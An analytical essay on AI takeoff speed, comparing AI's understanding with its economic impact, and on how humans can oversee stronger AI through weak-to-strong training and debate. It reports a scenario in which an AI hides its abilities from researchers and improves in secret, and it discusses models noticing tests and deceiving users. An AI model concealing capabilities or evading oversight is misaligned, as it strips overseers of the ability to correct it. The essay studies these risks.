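Suppose that AI gains 40 points a year in designing AI and writing software but only 5 in understanding politics, economics and war. With the original thresholds and a two-year lag, it transforms the world in year 4 and passes the experts in year 20. Faster progress in software would bring the transformation forward without improving AI's understanding, so in this case a faster takeoff favours transformation coming first.

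Luuk separates intelligence, knowledge and control. Intelligence is how well a system chooses which hypotheses to test, and control is the set of actions it is able and allowed to take. He scores each from 0 to 1 and adds three routes to impact:

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*.

Under Luuk's formula, a system with little intelligence (0.2) but plenty of knowledge and control (0.9 each) scores about 1.9. A system confined to a laboratory, with full marks for intelligence and knowledge but only 0.05 for control, scores 0.15. Luuk offers the formula as a rough scheme, so these totals aren't measurements. But they illustrate how a system with little understanding could transform the world if it follows good procedures and has wide authority, even while a system that understands far more changes almost nothing.

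The scale also leaves out price. New abilities often appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. An AI that cost $10,000 per hour of thought might understand the world better than any expert. It could advise a president but would still be too expensive to replace an accountant.

Human understanding may also improve, because people can learn from AI as chess players do. If *h* rises by a point a year, AI that gains 5 points a year passes the experts in year 25 instead of year 20. AI that gains 20 points a year passes them only about three months later than if *h* stayed fixed. Slow progress gives people more time to learn, so a soft takeoff makes it more likely that AI transforms the world before it understands it better than humans do.

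### The four combinations

Keeping *h* at 100 and *k* at 80, a change in the lag is enough to produce either order at either speed:

| Combination | Points a year | Lag | Understanding | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, understanding first | 200 | 2 years | month 6 | month 29 |
| Hard takeoff, transformation first | 200 | 2 weeks | month 6 | month 5 |
| Soft takeoff, transformation first | 5 | 2 years | year 20 | year 18 |
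| Soft takeoff, understanding first | 5 | 10 years | year 20 | year 26 |

Yudkowsky is the best defender of the view that takeoff will be hard and that AI will understand the world better than humans before it transforms it. In a typical case, a research prototype overtakes the experts in a few weeks, while regulators are still considering products based on much older systems.

Christiano is the best defender of a soft takeoff in which transformation comes first. In the 2021 discussion, he predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before any extreme change. He proposed measuring how long AI takes in each field to double its impact after its output matches people's, and estimated about a year rather than weeks. AI might then transform one industry after another while experts still understood the overall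 situation better than it did, although Christiano's argument doesn't depend on this.

### Soft takeoff with understanding first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for a long lag in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because there is a limit to how fast people, firms and institutions can change.

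In one hypothetical case, AI overtakes the best medical specialists in 2045, after many years of gradual improvement. Hospitals' buildings, staffing and contracts are still designed around human doctors. Insurers don't know how to price the AI's mistakes, and courts haven't decided who is liable for them. Banks, schools and power companies have similar problems. AI might then understand medicine, economics and engineering better than any expert while most people's working lives have changed only modestly.

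In the numerical example, AI takes four years to get from 80 to 100 in a soft takeoff, so understanding comes first if the lag is longer than four years. Slow adoption could cause a lag that long, but so could rival governments keeping their best systems secret or robots arriving much later than software.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for slow adoption, but not for the other part of the combination, that AI will overtake the experts in the meantime. They doubt that AI will forecast events such as elections much better than trained people, because they think nobody can predict much of what decides those events. The claim that AI will overtake the experts therefore needs a separate argument.

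Advice also spreads much faster than machinery. A government could ask an AI how to reform its taxes or win a war and act on the answer within weeks. AI could understand the world better than people for decades without transforming it only if decision-makers ignored its advice, or if the advice depended on things that take decades to build. A gap of a few years between understanding and transformation is much easier to believe.

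### Hard takeoff with transformation first

Suppose an AI is brilliant at designing other AI systems but knows little about anything else. It designs a better designer, which designs a better one still, and within weeks they are far better than people at AI research. They produce programs that break into computer networks and steer weapons, and their owner uses these to seize power. None of the systems understands politics or economics as well as an expert.

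In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky described a scenario that begins similarly but ends differently. An AI inside DeepMind helps to build smaller AIs, and its successor rebuilds itself. The researchers give the result ten times as much computing power, and it builds something "deeply general instead of shallowly general". The new system realises that it has to hide its abilities from people, and keeps improving in secret. General understanding therefore comes before the transformation. This is a serious objection to the combination, because a system that designs AI extremely well is likely to produce one with fewer gaps.

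The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, gives some reason to think that narrow systems could matter first. He expects the first AIs capable of decisive acts to reason about consequences only within certain domains. AlphaGo, for example, can work out the consequences of a move in Go but cannot reason about consequences in the physical world. He adds that some domains may be broad enough for misbehaviour within them to cause large problems. His remark supports a low *k*, but it isn't an argument that takeoff will be hard.

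The transformation also has to be over in about five weeks, because at 200 points a year that is how long AI takes to get from 80 to 100. If *k* were only 20, there would be nearly five months. A war, a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic might do enough damage in five weeks to transform the world, but nobody could complete an industrial revolution in that time. The most plausible version of the combination is therefore sudden destruction or a seizure of power. Some people would hesitate to call this a takeoff while AI surpassed humans in only a few skills.

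### A soft takeoff that turns hard

A takeoff can also change speed. Issawiki, a personal wiki with notes on AI risk, describes a scenario in which takeoff is soft until AI's general intelligence is slightly below human level, then becomes hard once AI crosses some threshold.

In a comment quoted there, Drexler calls it extremely implausible that humanity will confront high-level AI without first having AI that ingenious people with ample resources could use to decisive strategic effect. He expects any fast takeoff to happen in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". He thinks other scenarios are popular partly because people fail to imagine how AI of intermediate ability could be exploited.

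Suppose AI gains 5 points a year up to level 90 and 200 points a year after that. It reaches 80 in year 16, 90 in year 18 and 100 about 18 days later. With a one-year lag, AI has transformed the world by year 17, a year before it overtakes the experts. With a three-year lag, it overtakes the experts almost a year before it transforms the world. The order depends on whether deployment finishes before progress speeds up. Drexler's remark makes an earlier transformation more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because people may not have used the decisive AI by then.

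The speed can change without a sudden discovery. Christiano considers an AI that doubles the speed of all AI research, and suggests that the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the last, the whole series would end after a year. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists an intelligence explosion under both Christiano's slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's hard takeoff.

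Davidson's forecast includes a change from soft to hard takeoff, because he expected the last step, from full automation to AI far beyond people, to take no more than a year. For the earlier part, he gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would go from automating 20 per cent of AI research to all of it in under three years, and a 70 per cent chance that this would take under ten.

The length of the soft part is very uncertain. Davidson gave a 70 per cent chance that takeoff, measured across all cognitive tasks in the economy, would take under three years if training AGI needed only a hundred-thousandth of the computing power in his central estimate. In that case, AI might surpass the experts before most firms had adapted to it.

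Christiano also thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and later become willing. A law might have this effect. If it kept AI out of research laboratories but allowed it everywhere else, AI could transform the economy during the ban and overtake experts' understanding of the world soon after the ban ended. If the law also restricted AI in other industries, AI would be more likely to overtake the experts before it transformed the economy.

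### Whether soft takeoff means that AI stays below humans

A soft takeoff allows AI to transform the world while still below human level, but doesn't require it. If the transformation lags far enough behind AI's abilities, AI overtakes the experts before the transformation, even in a takeoff lasting decades. A takeoff that runs its full course ends, by definition, with AI far beyond human ability, so any period in which AI is below humans is temporary.

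An AI may understand a job better than people do and still do it worse. Suppose a job has fifty steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI knows the right step 99 per cent of the time but makes a mistake in carrying out 3 per cent of its steps. A human expert knows the right step 98 per cent of the time and makes mistakes in carrying out only 0.5 per cent. If the errors are independent, the AI completes about 13 per cent of its jobs and the expert about 28 per cent. If the expert carries out the AI's decisions, they complete about 47 per cent.

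One way to test whether an AI that performs worse than people also understands less is to have reliable people carry out its decisions, then compare the results with those of their own decisions. A robot may be too clumsy to repair a pipe even though the AI controlling it finds the leak sooner than any plumber. If a plumber does better with the AI's directions than without them, the robot's weakness is physical. But if the AI forgets the purpose of a long project or misjudges how a customer will react, its plan will be bad however carefully a person carries it out.

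Luuk notes that a system can also produce reliable results without much intelligence if it has good procedures and enough control. A pharmacy assistant with a good checklist may make fewer mistakes than a tired pharmacologist who knows far more about the drugs. The pharmacologist's understanding becomes useful when a patient reacts in a way the checklist doesn't cover.

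## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

By the end of 2026, AI systems could answer science questions more accurately than specialists, and one had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. The world economy was still growing at about 3 per cent a year, and nothing like an industrial revolution had happened.

AI has not yet transformed the world, so in any sense in which it already understands the world better than people do, understanding came first. In every other sense the order is still open, and nobody can confirm that transformation came first until it has happened.

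### Expert knowledge

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. On the larger set that the Diamond questions come from, experts answered about 65 per cent correctly in their own fields. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, even with the web and more than half an hour per question. Guessing would get 25 per cent. OpenAI later had specialists take the Diamond set, and they scored about 70 per cent.

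According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on science questions that need reasoning, but by March 2025 the best models outscored experts with doctorates. In November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of such questions, which leaves newer models little room to improve on that test.

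Every question on the test has a short answer that somebody already knew. A high score therefore shows wide knowledge and skill at solving hard textbook problems, but not that the system could have discovered the answers before anyone knew them, or that it would notice when a textbook rule stops applying.

Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, covers a much wider range of subjects. Its 2,500 questions come from about a thousand contributors and range from hummingbird anatomy to the translation of ancient inscriptions. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Early scores were below 10 per cent, and Google later reported 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

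The exam has no overall human score, because each question needs a different specialist. An AI that answers two-fifths of the questions correctly probably knows more than any one person but less than all the contributors together. Choosing questions that models had failed also made AI look weaker than a random sample of expert questions would have. Some of the official answers are wrong. The research laboratory FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts nearly a third of the chemistry and biology answers.

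### Research mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test by Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems at the level of their own research, each with a definite answer that a program can check. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved all but one of a corrected set of 43 problems, or 98 per cent.

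The nearest human baseline comes from easier FrontierMath problems. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on 23 of them. The average team solved 19 per cent, and the teams together solved about 35 per cent. Such a short time limit favours machines, and the same people might have solved many more problems in a month.

Whoever writes a test problem has already decided that it is worth solving and put it in a form with one right answer. Unsolved problems are a better test of discovery because there is no solution for an AI to remember.

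On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof after running several independent checking programs on it, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

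Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. According to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

This is strong evidence that AI can make discoveries in mathematics, but weaker evidence about its judgement, because a person chose the direction. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a program can check each attempt at a proof, whereas no program can check an economist's theory of recessions.

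### Forecasting against people

Forecasting tests cover politics, economics and war, and nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI programs with its panel of professional forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the panel by mid-2027.

The contest was already close. From January to April 2026, ten Pros and a team of the best bots forecast the same 99 questions, with the Pros' answers hidden from the bots. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of each team, on a scale where zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative score favours the Pros:

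| Tournament | Questions | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The 2026 gap is small enough that it could be luck. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. But compared individually, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot.

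Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup open to both people and AI. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the next Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI came first, second and fifth. The winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The newspaper cautions that the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that its forecasts extend only four months ahead.

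Rankings in such contests depend a lot on who is included. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. But *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it also came 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some questions concern data series such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and one AI ranked above the superforecasters on these market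 questions for the first time.

However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and seldom revised their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges that its own estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to test superforecasters again in the autumn.

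The market questions have a further weakness because forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. Matching the superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than repeating the market price.

Some AI forecasters make money from prediction markets. One developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. If an AI could do that regularly, market prices would no longer be efficient relative to it, in Arbital's sense. But one big winner among many traders is weak evidence that an AI can, since losers rarely publicise their results.

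These tests show little about causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says AI matches or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but not yet on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at these. Experts consulted for the 2026 article thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

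A conditional forecast may be accurate without identifying the cause, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. There is no good comparison yet of how well AI and people predict the effects of an intervention.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, says that AI's judgement is generally worse than ours, but that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's forecasting system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Christiano expected speed and numbers to make up for weak judgement in getting work done. They seem to do the same in forecasting, so AI may come to predict the world better than experts without first acquiring an expert's judgement.

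### Learning an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Knowledge from outside the games helps little, so the test measures learning rather than memory. Human testers collectively solved every game. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%.

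ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for September 2026. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it remembers:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider's | its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |

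The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the provider's harness is arguably fairer for comparing AI with people, since a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and used them to plan. Astra came closer to finding a law than the orbit model studied by Vafa and colleagues, which predicted the next position without learning Newtonian mechanics. But these games are easier to understand than the real world. People designed them to have a few simple rules, which don't depend on what a rival government believes, and a mistaken theory fails within a few moves rather than after ten years.

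### Where abilities are uneven

An AI system's skill at one kind of task has been a poor guide to its skill at another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open maths problem, but did badly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to memory. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels once the software let it keep its earlier reasoning. Some apparent gaps in understanding therefore come from the software around the model, which engineers can fix in weeks.

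Reliability varies too. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, took a test that required finding and using the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the model got 62.5 per cent of the questions right on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91 per cent accuracy on each attempt, which is low enough that someone would still need to check the work.

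Overall scores hide such differences. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results into one number, and ranked first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that score and two results from specialised systems. An OpenAI security model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and a Google robotics system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. Few human security researchers have found that many such flaws, but one error in every 25 parts would be a lot for a human sorter.

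### Output, adoption and productivity

Neither the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano's test requires nor the one-year doubling has happened. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year, or roughly an eighth over four years. American output grew by about 2 per cent in 2025, and part of that came from building data centres, which is spending on AI rather than a result of the work AI does.

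The US Census Bureau found that 22 per cent of American firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. At that rate, the share would take nearly ten years to reach 80 per cent, though technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption. The figure counts firms rather than work, so a builder who uses a chatbot to write letters counts as much as a software company that has reorganised everything around AI.

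AI adoption has gone furthest in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Something other than writing code, such as deciding what to build or getting people to want it, seems to limit the gains.

People also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, using AI on a random selection. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may well have gone, but the trial is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

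AI labour has meanwhile become very cheap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 500-fold in less than three years. So far, large numbers of cheap, fairly weak copies have not transformed the economy. But Christiano's argument depends on the copies being only slightly worse than experts, which models of that generation were not.

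AI advice is spreading faster than new ways of producing things with AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that clients of Mantic, a forecasting start-up, already use its AI in their trading decisions, and that the company has worked for the British government. A few such clients could have large effects that would not show up in a count of firms using AI.

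### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic stated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

AI leading 26 per cent of research tasks would raise research output by about a third if it did those tasks without people and all tasks were needed in fixed proportions. The real gain is probably smaller because people still supervise the tasks AI leads.

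According to OpenAI's safety documentation, as reported in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It is the first model OpenAI has released to do so. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, "High" meant that a model helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Full automation of AI research fell under a higher threshold, "Critical".

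There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit the pattern in software and mathematics, where AI is strongest when somebody has posed the problem well and can check the answer.

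*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. If the two became equal, their total would be 13 times as large a year later, assuming that present trends continue until then. Like the models that Ord and Tadepalli criticise, the estimate expresses AI research as an equivalent number of human researchers, which can hide a shortage of good judgement.

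### Which order the evidence fits

The answer depends on which kind of understanding matters:

| Kind of understanding | AI compared with people in late 2026 | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | ahead of any one person since about 2023 | understanding first |
| Accuracy of prediction | about level with the best people over a few months, and untested over years | close to understanding first for short forecasts, otherwise open |
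| Understanding causes | ahead in small artificial games, probably behind the best forecasters on real events | open |
| Discovery | capable of historic results in mathematics when a person guides the work | understanding first in parts of mathematics, otherwise open |
| Awareness of its own situation and of power | more often aware that it is being tested, with no good comparison on politics | open |

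If understanding the world better than humans means having broader knowledge, AI reached that point before transforming the world, and the question is settled. A stricter standard requires AI to outdo the best experts in every field that affects how a transformation goes. AI hasn't met that standard and the transformation hasn't happened, so the evidence doesn't yet show which comes first.

AI has crossed the range of human ability quickly within single fields. On science questions, it went from near guessing to beating specialists in about two years. In forecasting, it went from losing clearly to the Pros in 2025 to winning the Cup in 2026. Both were faster than chess, where AI took three decades to cross the human range. This speed favours the view that AI will understand the world better than humans do before it transforms it.

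But the crossings happened in different years, and they should have come closer together if every field depended on one missing ability, as Yudkowsky suggests. Kirgis and colleagues' two cases also suggest that a system could help prove the Riemann hypothesis without having good judgement about research. Transformation could still come first if AI takes another fifteen years to develop judgement and an understanding of causes while adoption continues, but it probably won't if AI takes two.

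### How each side reads the evidence

*Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the start of AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

If OpenAI is right that AGI has arrived, it arrived while the economy was growing at its usual rate. That counts against the soft takeoff of the 2021 debate, in which output grows extremely fast for several years before AGI. It also doesn't support the idea that crossing a threshold of generality changes everything at once, though the change may still come.

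Christiano argued in 2023 that the evidence was already moving towards his view that takeoff would be slow. He put that year's revenue from large general models at about $1 billion. Someone who expects a fast takeoff, he reasoned, might expect AI's yearly impact before takeoff to peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. That range covers six tenfold steps, and AI had already climbed two. If the peak was equally likely to fall in any of the six, someone expecting a fast takeoff would have given AI a two-in-three chance of reaching $1 billion, while someone expecting a slow takeoff would have expected it to get there. The odds should therefore shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5, which would turn even odds into 60 to 40.

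A critic replied that people who expect a fast takeoff but doubt that language models lead to AGI don't have to predict anything about language model sales. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy doesn't determine how fast tritium decays. Christiano answered that a fast takeoff does at least imply that language models won't transform the world before AGI. The critic's point still has some force, because a billion dollars is tiny beside the world economy and people on both sides could have predicted that AI would earn that much.

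Both camps have changed their minds about language models. Christiano said in 2023 that he had raised his estimate of the chance that scaling up deep learning would lead to transformation soon from 25 to 50 per cent. In an interview that year, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected the technology to become. Two years earlier, he had seen little but shallow patterns in such systems.

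Some people in the debate now think its original terms were too simple. They used to picture takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but developers have built systems that have some abilities most people once assumed only an AGI could have, while their other abilities lag behind. On this view, takeoff has begun, because these systems already speed up programming and mathematics, but their abilities are far more uneven than anyone modelled.

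Others reply that takeoff in Christiano's sense hasn't begun, so there has been little chance to see whether it is slow. His claim was about the state of the world when very powerful AI arrives, and the world is not yet radically different. They add that people who think takeoff is under way, or that superintelligence is a year or two off, are in effect predicting a fast takeoff. If a system appeared in 2027 and doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, because output would have grown by only about an eighth in the four years before. This would be true even after many years of steady progress on benchmarks.

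In surveys, AI researchers expect a long gap between AI's abilities and their effects. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier the two dates had been 2060 and 2164, so the expected gap fell from 104 years to 69. Changing only the wording of a question can move such dates by ten to fifteen years. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

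## What the order means for people's ability to check AI

If AI transforms the world while experts still understand the world better than AI does, people can judge much of what AI does as the stakes rise. Suppose an AI plans a country's electricity grid. An engineer who reads the plan may notice that it underestimates demand on cold evenings. If nobody notices, a town loses power one January, and engineers then know to check for this in the next plan.

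If AI overtakes the experts before it transforms the world, its plan may rest on reasons that no engineer can follow. An odd-looking proposal could be a brilliant solution, a mistake, or a step towards something the AI's owners never wanted, and engineers won't be able to tell which by reading it. They could still judge the AI by its results, as patients judge surgeons. But results take time, and people can learn from a bad result only if they survive it.

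The same difficulty affects training. Companies teach AI systems to behave well partly through human feedback. People rate a system's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common. Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment* imagines an AI that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A person rating the code wouldn't know whether it contained a security hole, so training could no longer discourage such holes. The essay compares people supervising vastly superhuman AI to first graders supervising people with several doctorates. For AI only somewhat beyond human level, its comparison is a smart high-school student supervising someone with one doctorate.

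People may also fail to check AI while they still can. If an AI adviser is right 999 times in 1,000, few people will keep checking its advice, just as hardly anyone checks a calculator. A country that uses AI to run its power grid may find it too disruptive to switch the AI off after the first warning.

### Whether weaker AI can make stronger AI safe

One leading plan for this period is to have AI do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this as a charitable reading of OpenAI's strategy. An AI too weak to be dangerous helps people make its successor safe, which helps with the next system, and so on. This works only if judging alignment research is much easier than doing it, a fairly narrow AI can do it, and each system is only a little more capable than the one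 that helped align it.

A slow takeoff gives each generation of AI longer to help. Researchers can also experiment on powerful systems during takeoff, which they can't do beforehand. One commenter on the post guesses that this makes time during takeoff ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. Another objects that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

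*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, allows for AI progress that accelerates sharply, as long as capability doesn't jump while computing power and research effort rise gradually. Researchers could then test their safety methods on each system before the next one arrives, though with faster progress they might need AI to do more of the safety work.

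Small steps can still add up to a large risk. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of aligning the next one, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60 per cent. People might repair an early failure, but only if they notice it.

Yudkowsky objects that AI weak enough for people to check is too weak to change the outcome. In the earlier numerical example, AI overtakes the best experts at level 100. Suppose people can check AI's alignment research up to that level, and AI becomes a real help at level 80. If AI improves by 5 points a year, people get four years of help that they can check. At 20 points a year they get one year, and at 200 points about five weeks. But if only an AI at level 110 could find a solution, people couldn't check its work, however slowly AI improved. A slower takeoff therefore doesn't answer the objection, which is about whether AI can find a solution while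 people can still check its work.

In some fields, people can check work far beyond their own ability. Most people need a while to find the two prime factors of 8,633, but they can quickly check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, even if the proof is too long for any person to follow. If alignment consisted of such problems, Yudkowsky's objection would fail.

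Much of alignment can't be checked this way. No program can confirm that a system will stay honest once it becomes far more capable. Situational Awareness points out that a paper can take years to write and only a couple of hours to judge, but concedes that GPT-2 couldn't have reliably caught a malicious GPT-4. It proposes that people align somewhat superhuman systems, which would then work out how to align vastly superhuman ones. People would therefore be trusting AI more capable than themselves before the hardest research began, which concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky.

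### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise vastly superhuman AI, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a weak AI in the human's place. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. A much larger model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, and calculated

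performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the small teacher scores 60 per cent, and the large model scores 90 per cent when trained on correct answers and 75 per cent when trained on the teacher's labels. Training on the teacher's labels has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much of what it needs, so the labels mainly have to bring that knowledge out. When they changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where these conflicted with the labels, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap.

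Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, although adding models of intermediate size between teacher and student helped. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Companies use such predictions to train their assistants, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

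The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4 had trained on text in which people did such tasks well, but no text contains the superhuman knowledge a future system might have. A future system will probably also be good at predicting people, so it could learn to give the answers its human teachers would give, including the wrong ones.

The students may succeed partly because they know different things from their teachers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student that scores 60 per cent can reach 75 per cent by learning from a teacher that scores 70. It examines complementary knowledge, where each model knows things the other doesn't, as a possible explanation. If this is right, a teacher whose knowledge and mistakes closely match the student's can teach it little.

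In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on the same problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days improving known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude took five more days to reach 97 per cent and cost about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

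### Judging a debate between stronger systems

A person who can't assess an argument alone might do better by listening to two AI systems debate it, since each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested this with an AI judge in place of the person. Two models defended opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the judge picked a winner based on the transcript.

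They compared models of different general ability, using ratings like those in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. In the main test, more capable judges chose correctly more often, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

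Stronger debaters didn't overwhelm the judges, which is encouraging. But Engels and colleagues also estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time across a gap of 400 points, using intermediate models as stepping stones where that helped, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who tossed a coin. With larger gaps, the estimate falls towards 50.

If success depends mainly on the judge, better debaters alone won't make people better overseers. The estimate extrapolates from simple games between old models, so its closeness to chance matters more than the exact figure.

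### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the hopeful argument more directly. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in small open models, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their false beliefs and revealing private information.

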